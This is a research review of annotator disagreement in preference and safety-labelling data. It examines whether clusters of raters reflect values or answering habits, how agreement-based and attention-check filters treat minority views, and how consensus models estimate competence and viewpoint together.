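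One of the global warming clusters had unusually many Republicans and people with higher degrees. Its members gave fewer "neutral" answers than others and agreed with technical claims that most people were neutral about, such as one about the oil sands' share of global emissions. Vitsakis and colleagues interpret this as the view of a well-informed audience. A habit of avoiding the middle option would also lead to fewer neutral answers. It wouldn't explain why the members agreed with some statements and disagreed with others, but their answers could reflect both a habit and an opinion.

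### Grouping people because they agree

Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (*Beyond Majority Voting*, 2026) studied 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering sentiment, emotion and hate speech. They reason that two annotators who independently give the same label share a perspective, so they cluster annotators who often agree. The number of clusters comes from the smallest number of labels that any text received, which was three in nearly every case, so it doesn't estimate how many perspectives exist.

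For sentiment and hate speech, they measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two people agree, and $p_e$ is how often they would agree if each kept their usual mix of labels but ignored the text. Correcting for chance agreement gives some protection against response styles. Two people who each call 90% of texts "neutral" at random will agree at least 81% of the time, but their expected kappa is zero. Kappa doesn't protect against shortcuts that depend on the text. Two people who label any text containing a swear word as hate speech will have a high kappa even if they read nothing else. For the emotion data, where a text can have several labels, the researchers used the overlap between two people's labels, which isn't corrected for chance.

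In 25 of the datasets, the number of annotators equalled the number of labels per text, so each person was a "cluster" of one. For the other 15, the researchers compared a majority vote of models trained on one cluster each with a vote of models trained on one person each. The cluster models did better on 11 datasets and worse on four.

That comparison is weak evidence about perspectives, because the score measures how well the final vote reproduces the annotators' majority label. A method could score higher while representing minorities worse. Belay and colleagues also give a simpler reason for the gain: clusters have more training data than individuals. In the Nigerian Pidgin sentiment data, one annotator contributed 7,982 labels and another only 676. Random groups of the same sizes would also pool the data, so they would be a useful control.

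### Heavy users of Chatbot Arena

In Chatbot Arena, people type their own prompts and vote between two anonymous models' answers. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, studied the 115 users in one public release who had voted at least 25 times. They found three clusters based on the writing style of the users' prompts, not on their votes. One cluster wrote formally, one wrote in informal fragments, and the third was in between. The clusters describe how people write prompts, and users in different clusters could still prefer the same answers.

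The researchers also ranked the models separately for each user. With Bradley–Terry scores, the average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking was only 0.04, which they take as strong evidence that people want different things. But the dataset has 20 models and the average user wrote 59 prompts, so a typical user saw each model about six times. With so few votes, a plain Bradley–Terry fit can rank a model first because it won its only comparison.

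Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess, gave an average correlation of 0.43 from the same votes. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Elo smooths individual rankings towards the aggregate, but each user's ratings start equal and change only with that user's votes, so they contain no information about the aggregate. The 0.43 therefore shows that individual votes partly follow the overall ranking, and the method used to calculate the 0.04 is probably a large part of why it is so low.

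Some of the remaining differences could come from the topics people asked about. Someone who asks mostly about programming will favour models that program well, and might favour others if they started asking about history. The researchers predicted users' Elo ratings from their topics and writing style with 35% less error than when they used the average user's ratings, but they chose the prediction model's design using the same 18 users they tested it on.

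None of these four projects used repeated items, reversed response order or controls for length to rule out an answering habit.

### Why would someone prefer longer answers?

Annotators differ in how much they reward length. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 ratings by 1,396 PRISM participants, comparing responses to the same prompt. Length, formatting and refusal language were at least as strongly associated with ratings as text measures of the qualities PRISM had asked participants about, such as factuality and creativity. The weight each participant gave to length was also stable across conversations, more clearly so than the weights given to most other features.

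A stable weight could reflect a taste for detail, a belief that detailed answers are better researched, or a shortcut by someone who hasn't read the responses. These lead to different predictions:

| | Taste for detail | Belief that detail shows quality | Shortcut without reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The longer response only repeats itself | prefers the shorter | may prefer the longer on unfamiliar topics | prefers the longer |
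| The annotator learns that the extra detail is wrong | depends on how much they value accuracy | prefers the shorter | no change unless they start reading |
| Asks for longer answers elsewhere | yes | often | no particular reason to |
| Time spent on longer pairs | more | more | about the same |

Taste has the best direct evidence. Chen and colleagues found that PRISM participants whose comments on their conversations asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, while those who asked for longer answers gave it more. This held even when the request came from an earlier conversation, so people weren't only explaining the rating they had just given. Someone who picks the longer answer without reading has little reason to ask for more detail in a comment. But the comments don't separate taste from belief, because someone who believes that detail shows quality might well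 ask for it too.

The evidence for belief is less direct. Psychologists have long described judgement as inferring hidden qualities from visible cues, and a reader who can't check an answer's accuracy may go by how thorough it looks. In PRISM, participants who said an attribute mattered to them favoured models that other participants perceived as strong on it, but they didn't favour responses that scored higher on a text measure of the same attribute. Their ratings apparently followed an overall impression, and length could contribute to that impression.

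*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that people's preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer, even when they weren't better on criteria critical to safety. If the annotators were looking for safe advice, length misled them. But they may have been judging something else, such as how much they learned from the answer.

Annotators in a cluster that prefers detailed answers may have a taste for detail, or they may take detail as a sign of accuracy. Those who take it as a sign of accuracy may want the same thing as everyone else and disagree only about how to recognise it. Good evidence that the longer answer is wrong should change their choice, whereas annotators with a taste for detail could reasonably keep theirs whenever both answers are correct.

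The French government's chatbot comparison site collects votes from the public, and *compar:IA* (2026) warns that some users may take shortcuts, voting on length, tone or formatting without reading both responses. It describes this kind of bias as hard to separate from genuine preference, and doesn't estimate how many users vote this way.

De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) observed people's reading more closely in *Tracing How Annotators Think*. They blurred the text of 1,000 response pairs and had 300 annotators reveal it by moving the mouse. Annotators revealed less than a tenth of the words in only 1.9% of trials, and some of those may have been accidental clicks. They therefore rarely failed to read altogether, but they had good approval records, judged only ten pairs each and knew that they should read carefully. Such failures may be more common in projects where people judge hundreds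 of pairs.

Annotators normally read only part of a response. They mostly skipped the end, and they skipped more of the response they rejected. If someone stops halfway through a long answer and chooses it, the unread half can only have influenced them by adding to the answer's length, which blurring doesn't hide.

Pairs of annotators who agreed had read about as much of the text as pairs who disagreed (58% and 57% of words). De Langis and colleagues conclude that skimming doesn't necessarily harm quality. They may be right, but annotators who skim and choose the longer answer will also agree with each other.

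Time spent is also hard to interpret without accounting for text length. *ResponseRank* (2025) tested response time as a sign of preference strength and found only a weak relationship, with a typical correlation of −0.08 within an annotator's own answers. Most of that relationship came from text length, because longer texts take more time and tend to produce weaker preferences. An annotator's average time is therefore less informative than whether their time rises with the amount of text.

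All three explanations could apply to different people in the same dataset, but only a limited number of people can be choosing by length alone. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones on average, and that length alone could not predict which response was chosen. If the longer response wins 55% of comparisons and other annotators have no length preference, at most 10% of the choices can come from people who always pick the longer one. The share could be larger if other annotators prefer shorter responses, which would partly cancel out the effect.

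### Why better prediction doesn't settle the matter

Researchers usually defend a set of clusters by showing that it improves predictions of ratings the model hasn't seen. This rules out some kinds of noise, because random ratings can't be predicted. But clusters based on answering habits can also improve predictions, since habits are often more predictable than opinions.

Suppose 20% of annotators always choose the longer response, and the rest choose it half the time. A common measure of prediction error is the average of $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. Predicting a fair coin toss gives an error of 1. Without clusters, the best model gives the longer response a probability of 60% and has an error of 0.971. With the right clusters, the error is zero for the length-choosers and 1 for everyone else, which averages 0.8, an improvement of 0.171.

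Suppose instead that the 20% read carefully and like detail, but sometimes find the shorter answer better and so choose the longer one only 80% of the time. Finding this group reduces the error from 0.990 to 0.944, an improvement of 0.045. Finding the group with the habit improves prediction almost four times as much as finding the group with the considered preference, so a researcher who keeps whichever clusters predict best will tend to keep those that reflect habits.

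To test their method, Barreto and colleagues invented annotators who like or dislike each of 13 measurable features of a response, such as its length or how many adverbs it has. Given ten choices by a new annotator of this kind, the method correctly predicted about 70% of that annotator's other choices. Although this wasn't the purpose of the test, it shows that the model can learn stable preferences from annotators who have no values and don't read for meaning.

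The same researchers derive a limit on how far the error on new people can exceed the error in training. For a fixed number of comparisons, the limit is lowest when every comparison comes from a different person, though they recognise that this isn't always practical. Data collected this way can also be poor for interpretation, because researchers need repeated answers from the same person to separate a minority from noise.

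A difference between annotators can also be real even when it does little to predict their choices. PRISM participants differed stably in how they weighted response length, but a typical participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate their individual weight well. Personal information improved the prediction of held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the average participant improved it by 1.11 points.

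### When clusters match something measured separately

A defender of value clusters can argue that some groups, such as those in the OpinionQA result, match attitudes measured in another way, and that answering habits can't easily explain this. People who click at random, or who favour one end of every scale, have no reason to divide neatly into conservatives and liberals. For habits to explain this split, conservatives would have to share one answering habit and liberals another, and those habits would have to produce recognisably conservative and liberal opinions on many questions.

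This is a strong reply for OpinionQA, but it depends on how independent the second measure is, because ideology there is also measured by a survey question. If that question and the opinion questions all listed the conservative answer first, people who always click the first option would form a conservative cluster and also label themselves conservative. A different kind of evidence, such as comments in people's own words, is less open to this problem, so the PRISM comments about length are useful despite their modest predictive value.

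A match is also evidence only for the interpretation that was checked. The method recovered ideology from political opinions, which makes it more credible in general but doesn't show that people in the PRISM cluster described as appreciating comprehensive answers actually appreciate them. Even when a description matches a cluster overall, it may not fit every member. A cluster of 90 sincere conservatives and 10 people who happened to click the same answers would still look strongly conservative.

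The absence of a match is harder to interpret. The DICES clusters cut across demographic groups, but people of the same age and country can differ in how much offensive language they tolerate. In PRISM, participants' rankings of the surveyed attributes by importance didn't predict how much they rewarded length, but their written requests did. The survey covered qualities such as factuality, fluency and safety, but not length.

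## Do filters for bad annotators remove minority views?

Filters that score annotators by their agreement with others remove honest people who disagree, at least in the two datasets where researchers could check. Most of the evidence on filters based on attention checks or speed is about the age, sex and education of the people removed, which is only indirect evidence about their views.

Filtering by agreement is common. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) reviewed papers that introduced datasets. Of the 46 that mentioned filtering out poor-quality data, 29 filtered by agreement. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) found three datasets whose creators excluded annotators for being inconsistent with the others, although people can reasonably disagree about how good an argument is.

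Readers often can't tell which annotators the researchers removed. *Who Annotates in NLP* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks from language-processing papers. Many papers didn't report annotators' backgrounds, and those that used annotators to evaluate models were especially likely not to report quality control.

### Three ways to rank annotators

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) compares three filters that score each annotator and remove the lowest scorers. The first uses MACE's competence score, which estimates how often an annotator gives the inferred true label instead of spamming. The second uses CrowdTruth's worker quality score, and the third uses average Cohen's kappa.

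Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *CrowdTruth 2.0*, wanted a score that wouldn't punish people for disagreeing about unclear items. The quality $Q_i$ of annotator $i$ is the product of two averages:

$$Q_i = \frac{\sum_{j,u} s_{iju}\,Q_j\,U_u}{\sum_{j,u} Q_j\,U_u} \times \frac{\sum_{u} s_{iu}\,U_u}{\sum_{u} U_u}$$

The left-hand average compares $i$ with each other annotator $j$ on every item $u$ that both labelled. If people give one label per item, $s_{iju}$ is 1 when the two labels match and 0 otherwise. The right-hand average compares $i$ with everyone else combined, where $s_{iu}$ is the cosine similarity between $i$'s answer and the others' vote counts. $U_u$ is the item's quality, the average similarity between the people who labelled it, weighted by their quality. The full version also weights each label by how consistently people use it. Every score starts at 1, and the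 calculation repeats until the scores settle.

Items that split the annotators have a low quality score $U_u$, so annotators are penalized only slightly for disagreeing on them. But a lone dissenter is penalized heavily, because the near-unanimous vote gives the item a high $U_u$. *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) gives the example of 19 people choosing A and one choosing B.

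Average kappa is the mean of annotator $i$'s Cohen's kappa with each of the other $N-1$ annotators:

$$K_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \frac{p_o(i,j) - p_e(i,j)}{1 - p_e(i,j)}$$

As before, $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance.

### Why always answering "safe" scores well

Suppose many honest annotators label 100 conversations as safe or unsafe. Sixty of the conversations are harmless, ten are clearly harmful and thirty are borderline. Seventy percent of the annotators are tolerant and consider the borderline conversations safe, while the other thirty percent are strict and consider them unsafe. Each annotator gives the answer that fits their view 90% of the time. Two spammers then join. One always answers "safe", and the other tosses a coin.

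| Annotator | Agreement with honest annotators | CrowdTruth quality after one round | Average kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant | 76% | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Strict | 69% | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Always "safe" | 75% | 0.65 | 0 |
| Coin-tosser | 50% | 0.29 | 0 |

A filter based on agreement or on these CrowdTruth scores would remove the coin-tosser first and then the strict annotators, before it reached the person who always answers "safe". That person matches the most common answer on 90 of the 100 conversations without reading any of them, while honest annotators agree less with the others whenever they make a mistake or hold the minority view.

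The same thing happens on any item with two possible labels. If a share $p$ of people give the more common label, someone who always gives it agrees with a share $p$ of the others. Two people picked at random agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is never higher than $p$ because $p$ is at least one half.

Kappa works better in this example because it corrects for chance agreement. The strict annotators also score well on kappa, but only because there are enough of them to agree with one another. If they made up 10% of the annotators, their average kappa would be 0.22, compared with 0.37 for the tolerant ones.

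### Testing the filters on real spammers

To test a filter properly, researchers need the answers of annotators whom the dataset's creators rejected, but few creators keep those answers. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and could use only two.

The first was DICES-350, a companion to the larger DICES dataset discussed earlier. In it, 123 US annotators judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, and the dataset's creators marked 19 of the annotators as spammers. The second was a survey of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers about their working lives, from *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023). Of its 207 respondents, 40 were marked as spammers. Fleisig and colleagues used 16 questions from the survey with seven-point scales.

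They first measured how many annotators each filter classified correctly. Removing nobody already gets 85% right in DICES-350 and 81% in the survey, because most annotators aren't spammers. A filter can improve on this only if more than half of the people it removes are spammers. No filter ever managed that in the survey. In DICES-350, MACE and kappa did so when they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, and did best at 2–4%, or about two to five people. CrowdTruth quickly did worse than removing nobody.

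This test is demanding because it treats losing an honest annotator as just as bad as keeping a spammer. A filter that removed 8 spammers and 12 honest survey respondents would find spammers at twice the rate of random removal but still lower the accuracy.

The researchers therefore also measured the distance between the average label of the remaining annotators and that of all the non-spammers. In the survey, this distance changed little while the filters removed fewer than 5% of respondents, but grew once they removed more. In DICES-350, it grew much faster with CrowdTruth than with the other filters. Some growth is inevitable because removing honest people, even at random, leaves fewer answers to average.

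Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of annotators based on their labels. That limit is about six people in DICES-350 and ten in the survey, so most of the marked spammers would stay.

All three filters also reduced the variety of answers, measured by entropy, which is highest when answers are spread evenly across the options. Entropy fell fastest with CrowdTruth. In the survey, every filter also lowered the standard deviation of the labels, but in DICES-350 only CrowdTruth did. Removing people who click at random should reduce variety, so a fall isn't harmful in itself. Removing people who always give the most common answer should increase variety.

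### Random and fixed spammers

Most of the marked spammers varied their answers about as much as honest annotators did, and the filters couldn't separate the two groups. The spammers who stood out, mainly in DICES-350, had unusually low entropy because they gave nearly the same answer throughout.

To see how this affects the filters, Fleisig and colleagues tested them on artificial spammers. All three filters caught random clickers well in both datasets. They did best when the number of people removed matched the number of spammers.

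Spammers who always gave the dataset's most common answer were much harder to catch. MACE identified all of them in DICES-350, but filtering with CrowdTruth or kappa never worked better than removing nobody. All three filters failed in the survey. The same answer was the most common one for most questions, so spammers who always gave it almost always matched the answers MACE inferred to be correct, and MACE rated them as more competent than the honest respondents.

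Kappa's failure is surprising, since someone who never varies their answer has a kappa of zero with anyone who does. Fleisig and colleagues attribute the failure to the relatively high agreement that the most common answer earns, but kappa is meant to correct for that. The cause may be a division by zero. When two annotators give the same single answer throughout, $p_o$ and $p_e$ are both 1 and the formula becomes 0/0, so the spammers' average could depend on how the software handles those pairs. If so, the result applies more to identical artificial spammers than to real ones, some of whom kappa did detect in DICES-350.

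### What the spam labels can support

The spam labels are themselves judgements. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe removing annotators who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. The finding that recognisable spammers give fixed answers is therefore partly a result of how they were identified. Someone who clicked at random but at a normal pace could have passed as honest.

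The survey labels are less circular, because Huang, Fleisig and Klein identified spam by reading respondents' written answers. But the low-entropy pattern was less clear in the survey. The survey also asked for personal opinions and experiences, so MACE's assumption that each question has one true answer did not hold.

Agreement with other annotators doesn't show that someone is right. In DICES-350, a safety expert labelled 30% of the conversations unsafe although most of the crowd called them safe. Each of these conversations would have lowered the agreement score of an annotator who shared the expert's judgement. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) cites evidence that combined labels agree disproportionately with white annotators, so agreement filters may well give other groups lower scores.

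Fleisig and colleagues didn't examine whether the honest annotators who scored badly shared a viewpoint or came from particular groups. Some may have belonged to a minority with a shared view, while others may have had unusual individual opinions or read less carefully than their "non-spammer" label suggests. Response style can also make an annotator look like a dissenter. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes an annotator who gave a core emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items and very rarely added a second. Low agreement with this person could come from their sparing use of labels as much as from a different reading of the texts.

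### The case for filtering

Keeping every annotator can also distort the labels. If 15% of annotators always answer "safe", a conversation that 55% of honest annotators consider unsafe gets only 47% of the votes for "unsafe", and a majority vote labels it safe. A bad filter can do similar damage. If it removes 15% of annotators, all from a minority that made up 30% of the pool, that minority shrinks to about 18% of those who remain.

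Careless answers are common enough for this to matter. Jones et al. pooled 48 crowdsourced studies about alcohol and found that checks identified about 11.7% of participants as careless, and the rate was higher on Mechanical Turk. Pew Research Center used a narrower category of "bogus" respondents, which included people who approved of everything regardless of the question. Bogus respondents made up 7% of a crowdsourced poll and 5% of polls from opt-in panels, but only 1% of polls from panels recruited by postal address.

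In *Why you shouldn’t trust data collected on MTurk*, Kay (2025) asked people about 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". Answers to most pairs were negatively correlated on Prolific and Connect, two other recruitment platforms, as they should be. On Mechanical Turk, over 96% of the pairs were positively correlated. Straightlining, or giving the same answer to every question, can produce this pattern.

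Common attention checks didn't fix Kay's data, and neither did recruiting only workers with a long record of approved tasks. Nearly half of the unscreened Mechanical Turk participants tended to answer the contradictory statements alike, compared with about 1% on Connect and nobody on Prolific. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing at most 5% of annotators, which would not fix data like these. Their limit comes from datasets where 15% and 19% of annotators were marked as spammers, and from filters that used only the labels. Where carelessness is much more common, recruiting elsewhere is probably better than stricter filtering.

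There is also evidence that attention checks detect less accurate answers, not just unusual ones. Li (2022) describes a survey after the 2018 US election that compared people's answers about whether and how they had voted with official records. For each type of attention check, those who failed were less accurate than those who passed. Voting records provide a right answer that doesn't depend on other respondents' answers, which preference data rarely have. Li still concludes that the best way to treat inattentive people depends on a trade-off, because dropping them can introduce bias if attention is related to the outcome.

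Projects that aim to collect diverse preferences also filter out many annotators. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) reports removing about 25% of its recruits after attention checks, minimum-time rules and later quality checks. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports removing more than 350 annotators who failed several checks, and asking for written reasons for 28% of choices. Checks like these don't require annotators to agree, so a careful annotator with a minority view should usually pass. However, passing can still depend on who the person is.

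### Who fails attention checks?

Comparing the annotators Aroyo and colleagues recruited for DICES-350 with those they kept shows that they removed 14 of 61 men and 5 of 62 women. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. They also removed 6 of 29 Black annotators, 5 of 30 white annotators and none of the 22 Latine annotators, but these differences are hard to interpret because they removed only 19 annotators in total.

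Rettig and Blom (2024), in *Investigating Respondent Attention to Experimental Text Lengths*, studied 4,026 members of a panel recruited to represent the German population. A text above one question told them to click a logo instead of answering. 79.4% did so when the text contained only this instruction, but only 41.1% did when it ran to four paragraphs. Annotators could also read less carefully when prompts and responses are long.

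Women, older people and people with more education were more likely to pass. Removing the 39% who failed would have raised the share of women from 48.2% to 51.6% and lowered the share with the least education from 15.5% to 13.2%. These shifts are modest given how many people would have been removed.

Speed limits can wrongly flag a different group, fast readers who follow instructions. About 10% of Rettig and Blom's respondents read faster than a common cutoff of 300 milliseconds per word but had still followed the instruction. Of these, 44% were highly educated, compared with 33% of the whole sample. Workers can also easily evade minimum times. In the Mechanical Turk survey, 41.5% said they did other things until the minimum time had passed.

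Some people fail attention checks because of how the checks are designed. YouGov, a polling company, found that removing a line break from an attention check helped people on small screens pass it. Phone users in its survey were more likely to be younger, poorer or less educated, so filtering on a badly laid out check could remove more people from these groups.

Checks can also miss people who give the same answer every time. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked people in 21 countries to rate how offensive 40 comments were, and removed anyone who failed one of five control questions. All five control comments were clearly inoffensive, so a person who always answered "not offensive at all" would have passed. The researchers also discarded answers of "I do not understand this message". Women gave this answer 5% of the time and men 3%, so this step, though reasonable, removed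 a larger share of women's answers than men's.

Demographic differences in who passes a filter don't necessarily mean that opinions are lost. *Analyze the attentive and bypass bias* tested attention checks in several survey experiments and found that only age and race were consistently related to passing, both modestly. Political variables showed no consistent link. This is some reassurance that the checks don't screen out political minorities, but it doesn't cover people with unusual views on, say, medical advice or offensive jokes.

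In *Data Quality Issues With Opt-In Panels*, Raynes and Marlar tested filters of varying strictness on 6,178 people in a 2023 Gallup study, using 20 signs of careless answering. Removing anyone with at least ten signs cut 1% of the sample, while removing anyone with at least two cut 44%. Under every rule, the people removed were somewhat more likely to be young, less educated, Hispanic or from the South. Yet the overall results moved only slightly closer to 24 external benchmarks, even when the filter removed nearly half the sample. Stable overall results could still hide a large change in a small group's answers.

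In a later Gallup study, *Monitoring Data Quality in Probability-Based Internet Panels*, Raynes recommends comparing results with and without the flagged people instead of removing them automatically. Researchers could do the same with annotator clusters. If a cluster disappears without the flagged annotators, the researchers need to find out whether those annotators were careless before discarding the cluster or naming it after a value.

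## Can one model estimate competence and viewpoint together?

A model can estimate both competence and viewpoint if it gives each group of annotators its own set of correct answers and scores each person against their group's set. This works well when researchers know who belongs to which group. It is riskier when the groups come from clustering the same answers that are being scored, because people who share an answering habit can then form their own group and appear highly competent by its standard.

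### Measuring knowledge without an answer key

Anthropologists who ask people about their culture often know neither the right answers nor who is well informed. Cultural consensus theory, set out in *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986), estimates both from how often people agree with one another.

In the model, person $j$ knows the culture's answer to a question with probability $D_j$, their competence, and otherwise guesses evenly among the $L$ options. Two people can give the same answer because both know it or because of a lucky guess, so the probability of a match is:

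$$P(\text{match}) = D_j D_{j'} + \frac{1 - D_j D_{j'}}{L}$$

If two people match on a share $m$ of the questions, the product of their competences is about $(Lm-1)/(L-1)$. Each pair gives one such equation, so three people give three equations, which are enough to solve for their three competences.

Romney and colleagues tested this on students who answered 40 true/false general-knowledge questions. For three of the students, the pairwise products were 0.35, 0.25 and 0.70. The first student's estimated competence is then $\sqrt{0.35 \times 0.25 / 0.70} \approx 0.35$, which matches the answer key. The other two come out at 0.99 and 0.71, although the answer key gave both of them 0.80. With all 41 students, the estimates correlated at 0.93 with the scores from the answer key. The model also inferred the right answer to every question except whether the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton.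 Most of the students wrongly believed this, and the model inferred the same answer.

The 1986 model assumes that nobody favours one option when guessing. Oravecz, Vandekerckhove and Batchelder, in *Bayesian Cultural Consensus Theory*, describe a version for yes/no questions in which person $j$ guesses "yes" with a personal probability $g_j$:

$$P(y_{ij} = \text{yes}) = D_j Z_i + (1-D_j)\,g_j$$

$Z_i$ is 1 if the culture's answer to item $i$ is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". With two labels, this equation is the same as MACE's, so the model treats dissenters the same way. Romney and colleagues say that their model applies only to people from a single culture, and only to questions about shared beliefs, not personal preferences.

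### Checking for more than one culture

If everyone shares one set of answers, competence alone explains who agrees with whom. The table of agreement between every pair of people then has one large eigenvalue. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the pattern one factor explains. Researchers usually accept that there is a single culture if the first eigenvalue is more than three times the second and nobody's estimated competence is negative. In the general-knowledge test, the first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71, a ratio of about five.

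In the earlier example of seven annotators against three, the correlation between two people is 1 within a group and 0.2 across groups. The first two eigenvalues are 7.2 and 2.8, a ratio of 2.6, so the check correctly rejects a single culture. If the split were eight against two, the eigenvalues would be 8.1 and 1.9, a ratio of 4.3. That would pass the check, although the two dissenters would still oppose the others on 40 of the 100 items. Oravecz and colleagues warn that a ratio above three never proves there is only one culture.

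The ratio of the first factor to the second can also pass when the population is deeply divided. In *Cultural Mixture Modeling*, Mueller and Veinott (2008) analysed 19 US Senate votes of interest to the AFL-CIO, a trade union federation. The first factor explained 25 times as much variation as the second, but more than half of the Senators had negative competence. Parties that vote in opposite ways produce a single strong factor with one party at each end.

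Spammers can look like a separate culture, depending on how researchers measure agreement. Suppose 20 people answer a balanced set of yes/no questions perfectly and another 10 always answer "no". If researchers count matching answers and correct for guessing, assuming "yes" and "no" guesses are equally likely, the 10 agree perfectly with each other and only at chance level with everyone else. The agreement matrix then has two nonzero eigenvalues, 20 and 10, which suggests two cultures. Using covariances instead avoids this because constant answers have zero covariance with any others, so the second eigenvalue falls to zero. Oravecz and colleagues describe both methods and note that the covariance method requires the culture's answers to be half "yes" and half "no".

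### Giving each culture its own answers

In 2012, Anders and Batchelder extended the yes/no model to several cultures. Each person belongs to one culture $c_j$, and the model replaces $Z_i$ with that culture's own answer, $Z_{i c_j}$. Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, did the same for ratings on a continuous scale. After rescaling the ratings to lie between 0 and 1, they model the log-odds of each rating $x_{ij}$:

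$$\mathrm{logit}(x_{ij}) = a_j\,(T_{i c_j} + \varepsilon_{ij}) + b_j$$

$T_{i c_j}$ is the culture's value for the item, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is a random error that is smaller for more competent people and easier items. The other two terms describe response style. A large $a_j$ spreads a person's ratings towards the ends of the scale, and $b_j$ shifts them all up or down.

Suppose a culture's values for two responses correspond to ratings of 30 and 70 out of 100. If two members make no errors, the one with $a_j = 2$ rates the responses 16 and 84, and the one with $a_j = 0.5$ rates them 40 and 60. In this model, the two members share a culture and differ only in style. *Consensus Analysis for Populations With Latent Subgroups*, by Anders, Alario and Batchelder, presents software that fits such models to yes/no, ordered and continuous answers.

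The researcher has to choose the number of cultures. Anders and colleagues recommend plotting the eigenvalues of the correlations between people, from largest to smallest, and counting how many come before the sharp drop. The researcher then fits models with about that many cultures, simulates data from each, and keeps the model with the fewest cultures whose simulated data reproduce the eigenvalues of the real data.

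In a simulation with three cultures of 20 people each and 30 items, models with one or two cultures failed this check. The model with three passed and put all 60 people in the right culture. The model with four also passed, but assigned no one to its fourth culture. Anders and colleagues say the model can recover cultures with as few as six members, but the eigenvalues may not reveal cultures that are small or whose answers correlate highly with another culture's. A minority that disagrees with everyone else only about risky requests could easily be small and also give answers that correlate highly with the majority's.

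Mueller and Veinott instead choose the number of groups with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a good fit and penalises each extra parameter. They found four groups of Senators, two almost entirely Democratic and two entirely Republican, without using data on party membership.

Mueller and Veinott also reanalysed a survey of 24 Guatemalan women about 27 diseases. The standard single-culture analysis had found no consensus on whether to treat each disease with hot or cold remedies. They found two groups, who disagreed about 14 of the diseases. Among those 14, one group tended to recommend hot remedies for contagious diseases and cold remedies for the others, and the second group did the opposite. The clustering hadn't used the women's answers about contagion, so this is good evidence that each group followed a rule about the diseases themselves. However, the sample is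 small, and Mueller and Veinott found the pattern only after forming the groups. The manual for the same software, CRANhaven's *Consensus Analysis, Model-Based Clustering, and Cultural Consensus Theory Applications*, also reports two clusters in the hot/cold answers.

### Schools of thought

In *Learning from Crowds in the Presence of Schools of Thought*, Tian and Zhu (2012) estimate reliability without assuming any correct answer. They assume that reliable people usually give answers that many others share, and that the answers to a clear task form a few tight clusters.

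For each task, the method uses the distance between two people's answers to estimate the probability that they belong to the same group. Adding up one person's probabilities gives the expected size of that person's group. The method then approximates the whole table of group sizes by a product:

$$\text{group size}_{ij} \approx \lambda_j\,\mu_i$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the person's reliability and $\mu_i$ is the clarity of the task. The groups form separately for each task, so the method doesn't assign anyone a viewpoint that carries across tasks.

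Tian and Zhu gave 402 Mechanical Turk workers nine tasks, which involved identifying objects in pictures, counting things and choosing the most beautiful images. The correct answers to the four counting tasks were 65, 5, 8 and 27. Estimates from the ten workers with the highest reliability scores were 65, 5, 8 and 26, while the median answers of all the workers were 60, 5, 8 and 24. The reliability scores were therefore useful where there was a correct answer.

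The clarity scores are harder to interpret. The task of counting apples partly hidden in a tree scored 10.2, slightly below the two tasks about beauty, which scored 11.8 and 12.4. Both kinds of task produced scattered answers, although only the apple task has a correct answer.

The method can also penalise people for reading the question in an unusual way. One picture showed 65 small human-shaped drawings, and some workers answered that it contained 0 humans, presumably because drawings aren't people. Tian and Zhu note that their method always rates these workers below those who answered 65, because more workers answered 65.

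In the seven-against-three example, the method distinguishes the dissenters from guessers but still gives the dissenters low scores. Tian and Zhu recommend combining several questions into one task when there are few answer options. Suppose each task combines ten of the yes/no items, four of them contested. The majority always forms a group of seven and the dissenters a group of three, so the dissenters get 3/7, or 43%, of the majority's reliability. Someone who tosses coins will almost never match anyone on all ten items, and so gets about 1/7, or 14%. But three people who always answer "no" would also form a group of three and get the dissenters' score.

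### NUTMEG

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, extend MACE to groups that researchers know in advance, such as age groups. For every item $i$ and group $c$, the model draws a true label $T_{ic}$, with all labels equally likely. As in MACE, annotator $j$ has a competence $\theta_j$ and a clicking habit $\xi_j$, but trying now produces the true label of the annotator's own group, $c_j$:

$$P(y_{ij}=k \mid T_{i c_j}=t) = \theta_j\,\mathbb{1}[k=t] + (1-\theta_j)\,\xi_{jk}$$

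These equations don't link the groups, so fitting NUTMEG gives the same result as fitting MACE separately to each group. If the researchers know the two groups in the seven-against-three example, NUTMEG gives all ten annotators a competence of 1, whereas fitting MACE to all ten together gave the dissenters 0.2.

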